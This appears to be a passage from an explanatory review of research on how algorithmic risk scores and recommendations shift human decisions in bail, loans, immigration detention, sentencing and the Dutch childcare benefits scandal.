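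These findings can all be true. Judges may already have been setting money bail more often for Black defendants before 2011, in which case more frequent overrides would continue an old disparity without widening it. The statewide gap could also widen if judges in mostly white counties followed the recommendation more closely, because white defendants would then benefit more on average even if every judge treated Black and white defendants the same.

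### Who takes the blame

Albright argues that judges became more lenient because the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to them. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. Kentucky's judges are elected, which gives them a reason to fear visible mistakes in particular. When a judge follows the law's recommendation to release someone, Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

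Albright's model of the bail decision shows how this could change a judge's decision. In the earlier example, misconduct cost the judge 4 and setting money bail had an expected cost of 1.0, so the judge set it whenever the risk was above 25%. Suppose the legislature's share of the blame reduces the cost of misconduct to 3. The judge now sets money bail only when the risk is above 33%. A defendant with a 30% risk is now released without money bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

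Albright derives a test from this model. If recommendations influence judges only by informing them about risk, Kentucky's recommendations should have had no effect, because the risk categories already contained that information. If recommendations reduce the consequences judges face for a mistake, judges should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants but not towards high-risk ones, which is what happened. This is good evidence against the idea that judges were only responding to better predictions. It is weaker evidence that they were avoiding blame, since other motives would produce the same pattern and nobody measured how much blame judges expected.

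Officials do sometimes talk about recommendations in this way. Albright cites a report that, after attempts at bail reform, judges in New York City routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Those judges were describing a legal requirement, though, whereas Kentucky's judges could reject the recommendation with a few words. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not been consistent with the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that ignoring a harsh assessment can increase blame, just as following a lenient one can reduce it.

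Elections offer a more systematic test, because judges who follow recommendations to protect themselves should follow harsh ones more closely when voters are paying attention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little. This fits the blame explanation, but judges also tend to give harsher sentences before elections. A judge who wanted to look tough might have detained the same defendants without any recommendation.

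Stevenson and Doleac had suggested that risk scores could give judges "political cover" to be lenient, but the small increase in releases in Kentucky made them doubt that this cover was enough. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and two successive governors championed reform. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after a broad bail reform that included risk assessment. In Virginia, where the legislature appoints and reappoints judges, a 2002 reform used a risk tool to recommend alternatives to prison or jail for low-risk, non-violent offenders. The share of eligible offenders who received an alternative went from 34% to 33%.

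A recommendation may protect a judge from blame only when the people who control the judge's career support it. Evidence from three states is not enough to establish this, especially since New Jersey changed much more than its risk tool.

### Measuring losses from the recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, offer a mathematical model of a related idea. Their judge can make two kinds of mistake: detaining someone who would have behaved well, at a cost D, or releasing someone who then misbehaves, at a cost M. Without a recommendation, the judge detains a defendant when the risk of misconduct is above

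D ÷ (D + M)

If D is 1 and M is 4, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

A recommendation gives the judge a reference point. The judge now compares each possible outcome with what would have happened if they had followed the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess take the next step from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, in which a loss relative to the reference point weighs more than a gain of the same size. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, the threshold becomes

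- λD ÷ (λD + M) when the recommendation is release
- D ÷ (D + λM) when the recommendation is detention

Suppose λ is 2. When the recommendation is to release, the judge detains only people whose risk is above 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. When the recommendation is to detain, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 9, or 11%.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant who has a 25% risk of misconduct. Detaining the defendant has a 25% chance of preventing misconduct with a harm of 4, for an expected gain of 1.0. It has a 75% chance of being needless, with a harm of 1, for an expected loss of 0.75. A judge with no recommendation would weigh gains and losses equally and choose detention. But a judge who treats the recommendation as the reference point counts the loss double, as 1.5, and chooses release.

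The same reasoning works in the other direction for a defendant with a 15% risk and a recommendation to detain. Release has an expected gain of 0.85 from avoiding a needless detention and an expected loss of 0.6 from possible misconduct. Doubling the loss to 1.2 is enough to keep this person in jail. The judge's estimate of the risk doesn't change in either example.

This model assumes that a mistake is worse for the judge if they went against the recommendation, whereas Albright's assumes that a mistake is less bad for the judge if they followed it. The two models can lead to identical decisions. For example, if a recommendation to release halves the judge's loss from misconduct from 4 to 2, the threshold becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 2), which is again 33%.

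McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest that outside pressure, such as audits, lawsuits or public criticism, could cause the extra loss. They expect this pressure to be lopsided, though. A judge who ignores a recommendation to release and jails a harmless person will probably escape criticism, because nobody will know that the person was harmless. If outside pressure were the only reason for the extra loss, Kentucky's recommendation should have had little effect. The increase in leniency there is easier to explain if following the recommendation reduces blame, as Albright argues, or if judges feel the loss themselves.

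The model implies that recommendations can do harm. A judge may learn things in a hearing that the algorithm cannot, for example from how the defendant answers questions. If the judge has too much to lose by going against the recommendation, the judge stops acting on that knowledge. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can then lead to worse decisions than no recommendation. They propose issuing the more distorting recommendation less often and withholding advice in borderline cases. A recommendation's effect should be greatest when the judge is very unsure and disappear when the judge is certain of the outcome, since there is then no risk of a mistake.

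That conclusion assumes that the judge and the algorithm's designer agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that when the judge and designer disagree, the pull of a recommendation may improve decisions by the designer's standards. Kentucky's legislature wanted its judges to release more people, so by its standards a recommendation with no pull would have been useless.

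### Obedience, effort and the meaning of "moderate"

Judges may have followed the recommendation because it was in a statute and they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a version of their model that fits this motive, in which any departure from the recommendation carries a fixed penalty, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. With the same losses of 1 and 4, a fixed penalty of 0.67 moves the threshold for detention to 1.67 ÷ 5, which is again 33%. Obedience and fear of blame would lead to visibly different decisions only if a judge were certain that the recommendation was wrong, and judges are rarely that certain about bail. In that case, an obedient judge might still follow the recommendation, but a judge worried about mistakes would not.

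Obedience to the statute explains some of Albright's results at least as well as fear of blame does. A judge who respects the statute has the same reason to apply it to everyone it covers, and leniency did increase at every score from 0 to 13. Fear of blame should matter less when a visible mistake is unlikely. Cutting a judge's penalty for a defendant's misconduct from 4 to 3 lowers the expected penalty by 0.3 if the defendant's risk is 30%, but by only 0.05 if it is 5%. Yet leniency increased by about as many percentage points for the lowest-risk misdemeanour defendants as for everyone else. This does not rule out blame, because the size of the increase also depends on how many decisions were close enough for a small reduction in the expected penalty to change them.

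The frequent overrides weaken both explanations. If judges had felt bound by the legislature's wishes or well protected by them, the median judge probably would not have rejected the default nearly two-thirds of the time. The law left the decision to judges, and whatever pressure or protection the recommendation added was too weak to change most of their decisions.

Effort may also have played a part. After the law took effect, judges had to give a brief reason for setting money bail but not for release. Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that even a little extra work makes people more willing to accept a suggestion. Effort could also explain why the effect faded, because judges who repeatedly use a stock phrase no longer have to think about it. Blame could explain the fading too, if judges found that voters held them responsible anyway.

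Judges may also have learned something about risk from the recommendation. A judge who heard "moderate" did not know whether that meant a 15% or a 40% chance of misconduct, and might have inferred from a recommendation to release every moderate-risk defendant that the chance was fairly low. Albright's test relies on the assumption that judges made no such inference. This assumption is safest for people with no risk factors and a misdemeanour charge, because judges would have considered them low-risk anyway.

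If judges follow recommendations to avoid blame, a recommendation should have more effect when it comes from a body that will publicly accept responsibility for the results. If they follow them mainly to save effort, the length of the explanation required for an override would matter more. A study could separate these explanations by randomly varying who issues the recommendation and how much explanation an override needs, and by asking judges for their own estimate of the risk.

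### Immigration detention and sentencing

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a risk tool to help decide whether to detain or release people. According to Albright, David Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2024) found that release rates fell by 50% after the tool stopped recommending release. Recommendations can evidently serve opposite policies, since adding them in Kentucky made decisions more lenient and removing recommendations to release at ICE seems to have made decisions harsher.

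It is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to the recommendations, because ICE's predictions changed at the same time. Some of the additional detentions may have happened because the tool no longer recommended release, and others because it now showed a higher risk. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need cases in which the recommendations changed but the predictions stayed the same, as happened in Kentucky.

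Even a clean estimate of how recommendations affect decisions at ICE might not apply well to judges. Immigration officers work for the agency that sets the recommendations, and an officer who ignores them may have to answer to a supervisor. Obedience is therefore a more likely reason for following a recommendation at ICE than in a court, where the judge is independent of the people who wrote it.

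Sentencing guidelines recommend a punishment based on the offence and the offender's record, but officials sometimes miscalculate the recommendation. Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, which used these mistakes to compare similar cases with different recommendations. Recommendations that were too high or too low by mistake still affected the sentences that judges imposed. These errors reflect nothing about the offender, so better information cannot explain their effect. But judges who did not notice the mistake may have believed that the recommendation was informative, and the study cannot separate that belief from a wish to avoid blame.

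## How a risk score changes the weight given to risk

A risk score can make an official more cautious even when it comes without a recommendation. A typical score estimates the chance of one bad outcome, such as a missed court date or an unpaid loan, but not the good that release or a loan might do. Officials who see that number in every case may come to care more about avoiding the bad outcome, even as their estimates of its likelihood improve. According to Green and Chen, more than 100 civil rights and social justice organisations have warned that scores could make judges harsher in this way.

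### Better estimates and fewer loans

In a hypothetical example, an official handles 1,000 applications for government home-improvement loans and tends to overestimate the risk of default.

| Applicants | True risk of default | Official's estimate without a score | Official's estimate with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 12% | 6% |
| 300 | 15% | 25% | 17% |
| 200 | 25% | 40% | 27% |

Without a score, the official rejects anyone whose risk seems higher than 30% and approves 800 loans. The score makes every estimate more accurate. If the official kept the 30% limit, all 1,000 applicants would get a loan. But seeing a default risk on every form makes the official more worried about defaults, so the official lowers the limit to 15%. Only the first 500 applicants get a loan. The better estimates added 200 loans and the extra caution removed 500, leaving 300 fewer than without the score.

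Like the threshold for a hotline flag, the limit implies how bad each error is relative to the other. With a limit of 30%, the official treats a default as about 2.3 times as bad as turning away someone who would have repaid, and with a limit of 15%, as about 5.7 times as bad.

An auditor who compared only the decisions would see approvals fall from 800 to 500, and might conclude that the score had raised the official's estimates. If the limit had fallen only to 26%, the official would have approved 800 loans with or without the score. The auditor would then conclude that the score had no effect, although it had changed both the estimates and the limit.

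The size of each part also depends on which change is counted first. If the lower limit were applied first, to the official's old estimates, the extra caution would remove 300 loans and the better estimates would then add none. Green and Chen count the change in estimates first because they want to compare what happened with what supporters of risk scores expect.

Earlier experiments compared only decisions. In one, seeing a risk assessment led 83 law students to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. In another, seeing one made 340 judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a richer one. The students and judges may have cared more about risk, or they may have changed their minds about how risky each defendant was.

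The same problem affects *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a field experiment in which a judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation in randomly selected cases. Lee and colleagues report that providing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge may have ignored it, or changes in the judge's risk estimates and caution may have cancelled each other out.

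### The bail and loan experiment

To separate the two, Green and Chen needed to know both how risky people thought each case was and what they decided. In May 2020 they recruited 2,685 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 2,140 who finished and passed comprehension and attention checks. Of these, 1,040 handled bail cases and 1,100 home-improvement loans. Participants completed a tutorial on the aims these decisions have to balance, then read short profiles of real defendants or real Lending Club borrowers.

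In each task, a random half of the participants saw a model's risk score with each profile. The score was a percentage in steps of ten and came with no recommendation. The models were about as accurate as those in use. Green and Chen then randomly assigned about three-quarters of participants to make decisions about 30 people and the rest to estimate the risk for 40 people.

They had different people estimate risk and make decisions, because asking decision-makers for an estimate would make them think about risk even without a score, which could hide the score's effect. For each defendant or applicant, they used the average estimate as the "perceived risk" for the people making decisions. They calculated this average separately with and without the score, from about 18 people's estimates each time.

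The next step was to fit a curve linking perceived risk to the chance of detention or rejection. For bail, the equations were

log odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60 × R without the score

log odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87 × R with the score

R is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so R is 3 when the perceived risk is 30%. The log odds use the natural logarithm. At a perceived risk of 30%, the first equation gives log odds of −0.94, or a 28% chance of detention, and the second gives −1.27, or 22%. If the score had changed only people's estimates of risk, the two equations would have been the same. For loans, the equations were −4.15 + 0.60 × R without the score and −3.41 + 0.65 × R with it.

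| Perceived risk | Chance of detention without the score | Chance of detention with the score | Chance of loan rejection without the score | Chance of loan rejection with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

In the bail task, the score made people more sensitive to differences in risk, so they detained fewer defendants who seemed low-risk and more who seemed high-risk. In the loan task, it made them more cautious at every level of perceived risk. Green and Chen do not know why the tasks differed. They suggest that people already think about risk in bail cases and the score reinforces this habit, while in loan cases it introduces a new worry.

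### How much the decisions changed

When participants saw the score, the average perceived risk that a loan applicant would default fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, closer to the 15.3% who actually defaulted. Yet the rejection rate hardly changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Green and Chen used a simulation of about 4,200 other applicants to estimate what would have happened if the score had changed people's estimates of risk but not the weight they gave it. Rejections would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%. With the extra caution included, they were 23.2%. The paper's headline figure of 8.3% is the difference between 14.9% and 23.2% in percentage points. That is about ten fewer loans for every 100 that people would have approved with better estimates and their old priorities. Compared with having no score, approvals fell by only one percentage point.

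The bail figure of 1.9% is also in percentage points. In a simulation of about 4,400 defendants, the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants was 5.6 points when only estimates changed and 7.5 points when priorities changed too, a difference of 1.9 points. The gap widened because the change in priorities reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants but only 3.0 points for Black defendants.

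A steeper curve can widen the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants even if people treat everyone with the same perceived risk alike. Green and Chen's 2019 experiments suggest they do not always do so. With the score, average perceived risk was about 41% for Black defendants and 36% for white defendants. On the curve without the score, those risks lead to detention rates of about 43% and 36%. On the curve with the score, they lead to rates of about 42% and 32%, so the same five-point difference in perceived risk produces a gap of ten points instead of seven.

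The change in the gap is less clear in the actual decisions. The paper reports a gap of 8.8 points without the score and 10.4 with it, but its average detention rates for each race imply a smaller increase, from 9.0 to 9.6.

Participants did not seem to notice any change in their priorities. When asked to divide 100 points among the aims of a loan decision, those who had seen scores gave an average of 39 to the likelihood of repayment, and the others gave 41. People who had seen scores also expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. So an agency could not detect this kind of change by asking its staff.

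### Other explanations for the curves

One group estimated risk and another made the decisions, so the loan result depends on the assumption that the score lowered both groups' estimates by about the same amount. It may not have, because estimators could earn a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy, which gave them a reason to follow the score, while decision-makers received a flat $3. If decision-makers paid less attention to the score, they may still have thought the applicants were fairly risky, and their rejections would be due less to extra caution than the curves suggest.

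Green and Chen accept that the score may have influenced decision-makers' estimates less, but think this cannot explain the result. They point out that almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell faced a higher rejection rate with the score, and find it implausible that the score lowered one group's estimates and raised the other's. But if decision-makers had ignored the score completely, about half of the applicants would have had a higher rejection rate by chance. Across applicants, changes in rejection rates tended to follow changes in perceived risk, which is better evidence that decision-makers used the score. They may still have used it only partly, which would account for some of the 8.3 points.

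The bail result has a different weakness, which is that a score can make the curve steeper without changing anyone's priorities, by bringing people's estimates of risk closer together. Participants' estimates for the same person varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Suppose that everyone detains defendants whose risk they put above 45%, and that the average estimate for one defendant is 55%. Without a score, some people will put the risk at 40% and release the defendant. If a score brings the estimates closer together, almost everyone will detain the defendant. Likewise, almost everyone will release a defendant whose average estimate is 35%.

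The fitted curves are compatible with this. The perceived risk at which people detained half of defendants was about 46% without the score and 45% with it. For loans, the equivalent point fell from about 69% to 53%, which greater agreement would not explain. Green and Chen consider whether the score made people more confident in their estimates, and reject this partly because participants did not report more confidence. That reason doesn't rule out greater agreement, because people can agree more without feeling more confident.

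The loan task is therefore better evidence of a change in priorities, provided that decision-makers did lower their estimates. A future experiment could check whether they did by asking them to estimate a few cases after their last decision, when the question could no longer affect their choices.

### Why a number might have this effect

A possible reason is that people give more weight to whatever appears as a number. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) asked 2,000 people to choose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the company (95% against 80%) but less likely to stay (70% against 90%). They randomly varied which chances appeared as numbers and which as words, and told participants what each word meant ("likely" meant 70%, for example).

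| What appeared as a number | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Chance of advancing only | 44.2% |
| Chance of staying only | 21.8% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Neither | 32.7% |

The information was the same each time, so its form caused the differences. Chang and colleagues think that numbers have more influence because they are easier to compare. In a related experiment on choosing restaurants, participants did not rate cost as more important when it appeared as a number. Similarly, Green and Chen's participants did not report new priorities.

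This could apply to a bail form that gives a percentage for the risk of rearrest but only words, or nothing, for the harm of losing a job while in jail. Adding numbers for the harms of detention might then restore the balance, since people made similar choices with two numbers and with none. But Chang and colleagues' explanation fits the bail curve better than the loan curve. If numbers make differences easier to compare, people should respond more to differences in risk, as they did with bail. It is less clear why they would also reject more loan applicants who seem safe.

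### Evidence from professionals

Green and Chen's participants were not officials, and their decisions affected nobody. They averaged 19 minutes on the whole experiment, including the tutorial and surveys, which left well under 40 seconds for each decision. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) found that judges' decisions, unlike online workers' predictions, depend partly on factors unrelated to the chance of rearrest. Professionals with settled views about those factors might be harder to influence. Green and Chen reply that finance professionals are also less willing to take risks after a reminder of risk, and that judges have many of the same biases as laypeople.

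There seems to be no direct replication with officials. Before the main experiment, Green and Chen repeated a smaller trial of the bail task, and average detention rates for 100 defendants were almost the same both times (a correlation of 0.97). But both trials used Mechanical Turk workers, so this shows only that the method gives consistent results with such people.

Two recent experiments collected both estimates and decisions from professionals, but neither tested whether AI changed their priorities. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 149 loan specialists, who averaged 12 years' experience, to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying and then approve or deny the loan. Specialists were about two percentage points more accurate when they saw an AI's full risk score than when they had no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that the score does not change how specialists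 weigh approving someone who won't repay against denying someone who would. The specialists also had little reason to consider other aims, because they earned ten cents each time they approved someone who repaid or denied someone who did not.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists give the probability of disease and decide whether a patient needed follow-up. AI predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The researchers blame the way radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own view. They gave it too little weight, and treated it as independent evidence even though both came from the same X-ray. In the researchers' model, a radiologist recommends follow-up when

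P(disease) ÷ P(no disease) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed disease

The study uses the same right side for a given radiologist with and without AI. It therefore shows that accurate predictions can fail to help for reasons unrelated to priorities, but it doesn't show that the radiologists' priorities stayed the same. Estimating the right side separately with and without AI would test whether they did.

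*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that an algorithmic tool reduced harm to children. The paper attributes this to workers assessing risk better, for instance because they spent less time searching for data and more time thinking. Its model fits the main results without including any change in workers' priorities. Lee and colleagues note that judges in Virginia who received risk scores at sentencing continued to show leniency to young defendants with high scores, so risk evidently did not displace every other consideration.

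Tennis offers clearer evidence that an algorithm can change how professionals weigh errors. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' calls before and after players could challenge them using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that locates the ball to within a few millimetres. Officials made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so it gave them no new information about the ball. Yet once challenges were possible, officials mistakenly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and mistakenly called "out" 4.1 points less often for balls up to 20 mm inside it.

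Almog and colleagues think that officials wanted to avoid wrong "out" calls because these stop play, and reversing one can lead to an argument over whether to replay the point. This explanation resembles Albright's account of blame more than Green and Chen's account of attention to risk. The settings differ, however, because a judge sees the score before deciding, whereas a machine may publicly correct an official afterwards.

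### A change of policy without a vote

If Green and Chen are right about the effect, the extra caution might still be an improvement, because people may have been giving too little weight to risk. No experiment can settle how much a default should matter compared with a family's need for a safer house. But in the loan simulation, about four-fifths of the additional rejections were of people who would have repaid. Rejections of such people rose from 11.5% to 18.1% of all applications. For a programme meant to help people whom banks turn away, that is a lot of good applicants to reject in order to prevent a few defaults.

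The bail result is easier to defend. The change in priorities reduced detention overall, and fewer of those detained would have behaved well if released. Someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail could welcome this result, but someone who cares mainly about racial equality might not.

Green and Chen object that nobody would have chosen either result. A legislature that approves a risk score to make estimates more accurate has not voted to make loans harder to get or to accept a wider racial gap in detention. Kentucky's legislature, by contrast, openly told judges to release more people, and voters could object.

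Officials' priorities were never entirely under democratic control. Kentucky's judges differed greatly in how often they released people on the same recommendation, and no legislature had voted for those differences. But across a state, lenient and strict officials partly offset one another. A score that makes most of them more cautious shifts the overall result.

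## Following advice selectively, according to whom it concerns

A risk score may influence an official more for some people than for others. In selective adherence, people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person it concerns. An official who expects immigrants to break the rules might accept a high score for an immigrant at once but look for reasons to doubt the same score for someone else.

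This can lead to unequal treatment even if the model is fair. Suppose a model gives a high risk score to 100 immigrants and 100 other applicants, and is equally accurate for both groups. If officials reject 80 of the immigrants and 60 of the others, an audit of the model will find nothing wrong. In the crisis-hotline experiment, by contrast, the advice itself was biased. One reason to leave decisions to people is that they can catch a model's unfair results, but people who follow advice selectively add unfairness of their own.

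### Three teachers and one lost contract

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants chose which of three teachers would lose a contract. They saw a score predicting the teachers' performance, which the instructions described as 95% accurate, and a written evaluation that contradicted it.

In the first experiment, 605 people made the choice. Among those who read that the score came from an algorithm, 11.5% followed it, compared with 11.9% of those who read that it came from human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias.

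The result rules out a large preference for the algorithm, but not a modest one. If the two groups were about the same size, the true adherence rate for the algorithm could plausibly be from 5.5 percentage points below the rate for the experts to 4.7 points above it. Only about 12% of people follow any advice, so four extra points would be a substantial difference.

People may also have deferred to the algorithm and the experts equally. Someone who trusts any official-looking number would follow both, and the comparison would show no difference. Measuring deference to the score itself would have required a group that saw only the written evaluations. The true figure could be lower than 11.5%, because some participants may have picked the low-scoring teacher for other reasons. Anyone who clicked at random would pick that teacher a third of the time, so if one in ten participants did this,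 they would account for about three percentage points.

The experiment also put the contrary evidence in front of participants, which made the score's possible error easy to notice. It could therefore test whether they gave that evidence too little weight, but not whether they would have looked for it. An official with little time to read a long file may miss the evidence that contradicts the score.

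It is not even clear that following the score was a mistake. Suppose that the score and the evaluation each give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a teacher is the weakest of the three, that both verdicts seemed equally likely beforehand, and that the two sources make errors independently. If the score is 95% accurate and the evaluation 80% accurate, then when they disagree, the chance that the score is right is

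0.95 × 0.20 ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.83

On these assumptions, a participant who believed the stated accuracy should have followed the score unless the evaluation was more than 95% accurate. About 88% of participants did not follow it. They may have doubted the 95% figure, or thought it wrong to dismiss someone because of a number when the written account was favourable. Either way, the experiment is better evidence that people will override a score when they see a reason to than that they do so wisely.

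### A Moroccan-Dutch teacher or a Dutch one

The second experiment, with 904 people, again found no sign that participants followed the algorithm more than the experts. It also varied the ethnic background of the teacher whom the score rated lowest. When that teacher was Moroccan-Dutch, 12.3% of participants followed the score, compared with 8.6% when the teacher was Dutch.

If the difference is real, a Moroccan-Dutch teacher would be about 40% more likely to lose a contract on the same contradicted score. But the statistical evidence is weak. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted the direction of the difference and used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in that direction. It gave a p-value of .042, just under the usual limit of .05. A two-sided test, which counts differences in both directions, gives .083, meaning that if ethnicity made no difference, chance would produce a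 gap at least this large about one time in twelve. The two-sided figure implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.5 to 7.9 percentage points.

The result is also weaker without the participants who were not paying attention. We would expect some weakening, because a smaller sample makes any difference harder to detect. But people who click at random do so whatever the teacher's name, so removing them should make a real difference larger.

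Another problem is that no participants chose among the teachers without seeing a score. Some may have been prejudiced against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and would have picked that teacher whatever the score was. That would be discrimination but not selective adherence, because the advice would not have affected their choice.

The ethnic difference did not change significantly when the advice came from an algorithm rather than a person. If people do follow advice selectively, they may do the same with a colleague's opinion. An agency that replaced human advisers with a model would then still have the problem, even if the model treated everyone alike.

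### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran their third experiment soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, which led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. The benefits office, Toeslagen, had wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded that some of them repay thousands of euros. It had also used a risk model that took nationality into account. The researchers see the scandal as an example of selective adherence, but official documents suggest that most of the staff who handled the cases the model selected never saw its scores, so they could not have followed them selectively.

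The most detailed account of the model is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The office began using the model in 2013 to decide which applications staff should check by hand before payment. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, and scored it from 0 to 1.

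One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Someone with Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between other nationalities. Being a foreign national raised the score but was never enough by itself to get an application selected. The law requires applicants to live in the country lawfully, not to be Dutch, and no indicator measured lawful residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other violations (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

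Staff beliefs about foreigners were part of why the office used nationality as an indicator. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, the office included it for two reasons. A criminal group had recently brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names, and staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes struggled with the process.

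The model's first examples also came mainly from applications that staff had already checked. If staff had been quicker to find fault with foreign applicants, the model would have learned to predict more errors for them. Later, as the model received more correct applications from foreign nationals, nationality counted for less. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

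The people with the highest scores were nevertheless a vulnerable group. Among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit, the ministry found a disproportionate number of foreign nationals, single parents and families with an income under €20,000. This may be partly because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits, but the ministry could not rule out bias.

### What staff did with the selected files

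Each month the model ranked the applications, and staff checked those at the top. They did not know why an application had been selected. Being asked to check it may have made them suspicious, but they saw no score to anchor on and no stated accuracy to trust.

An official count, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, gives the 2014 to 2019 results for 26,054 childcare benefit files on 20,022 people.

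| Result of the check | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
| Benefit lowered | 6,155 | 24% |
| Benefit unchanged | 7,866 | 30% |
| Benefit raised | 1,813 | 7% |

Staff left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 37% of cases, so they did not treat selection by the model as proof of an error. They stopped or lowered it in the other 63%, but many of those decisions are poor evidence of whether the parent was entitled to the money, so the figure does not show that the model was good at finding errors. In 6,699 cases, about two-thirds of those where the benefit stopped, staff had asked for evidence and never sent a reminder. In its 2021 letter, the ministry acknowledged that parents wrongly lost money when they did not send documents or when the office failed to record them properly.

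The rules were also harsh. Until the end of 2019, staff could stop a parent's benefit and reclaim earlier payments because some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of their share of the childcare costs (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022). By the time of the count, the organisation compensating victims of the scandal had recognised 4,451 of the 20,022 people selected (22%) as victims, some of them provisionally.

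A model that selects files for checking can cause unequal harm even if staff treat every file they check the same. In an invented example, staff wrongly stop the benefit in 10% of the files they check, whoever the applicant is, and the model selects 6% of foreign applicants and 2% of Dutch ones. Wrongful stops then affect 0.6% of foreign applicants and 0.2% of Dutch ones. The difference comes entirely from who is checked. Making staff more willing to override the model would not remove it, since staff who cannot see a score have nothing to override.

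The office could have mixed randomly chosen files with the model's selections and compared how staff treated similar cases, to test whether staff were harsher on files because the model had selected them. Staff did check some randomly chosen applications over the years to help train the model, but the published count does not separate the results of these checks from the rest.

### Where staff did see the scores

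Some staff did see the scores. The office added them to reports of possible organised fraud. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) summarises the accounting firm PwC's inquiry into this practice. In three preliminary analyses, the office used the scores to help decide whether to open a fraud investigation. The scores were also among the stated reasons for a separate investigation of 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit.

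The office also used scores to choose addresses for joint inspection projects with other agencies. It proposed 107 addresses at least partly because of their scores, including 56 for that reason alone. Benefits later changed at 11 of the 107. This low rate does not show that the scores were poor, because inspectors visited only addresses that at least two agencies had proposed, and nobody knows how many of the 107 they visited.

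These cases are closer to selective adherence, since officials saw a score and could choose how much weight to give it. But the inquiry's results do not show whether they gave a high score more weight when the parent was foreign. There is better evidence that some staff treated nationality itself as a warning sign. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found a 2013 request for monthly figures on applicants' nationalities, which the office wanted so it could spot unusual activity by particular groups. In one e-mail, an employee asked for a list of applications by ethnicity to see whether anything looked strange. The tax administration later said the employee had meant nationality. In two fraud investigations, staff requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality.

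The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, examined the benefits office's methods as a whole in its *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022). It concluded that the methods had affected people of foreign origin considerably more often than others, and that this was enough to presume indirect discrimination. When a parent complains, the office therefore has to prove that it did not discriminate in that case.

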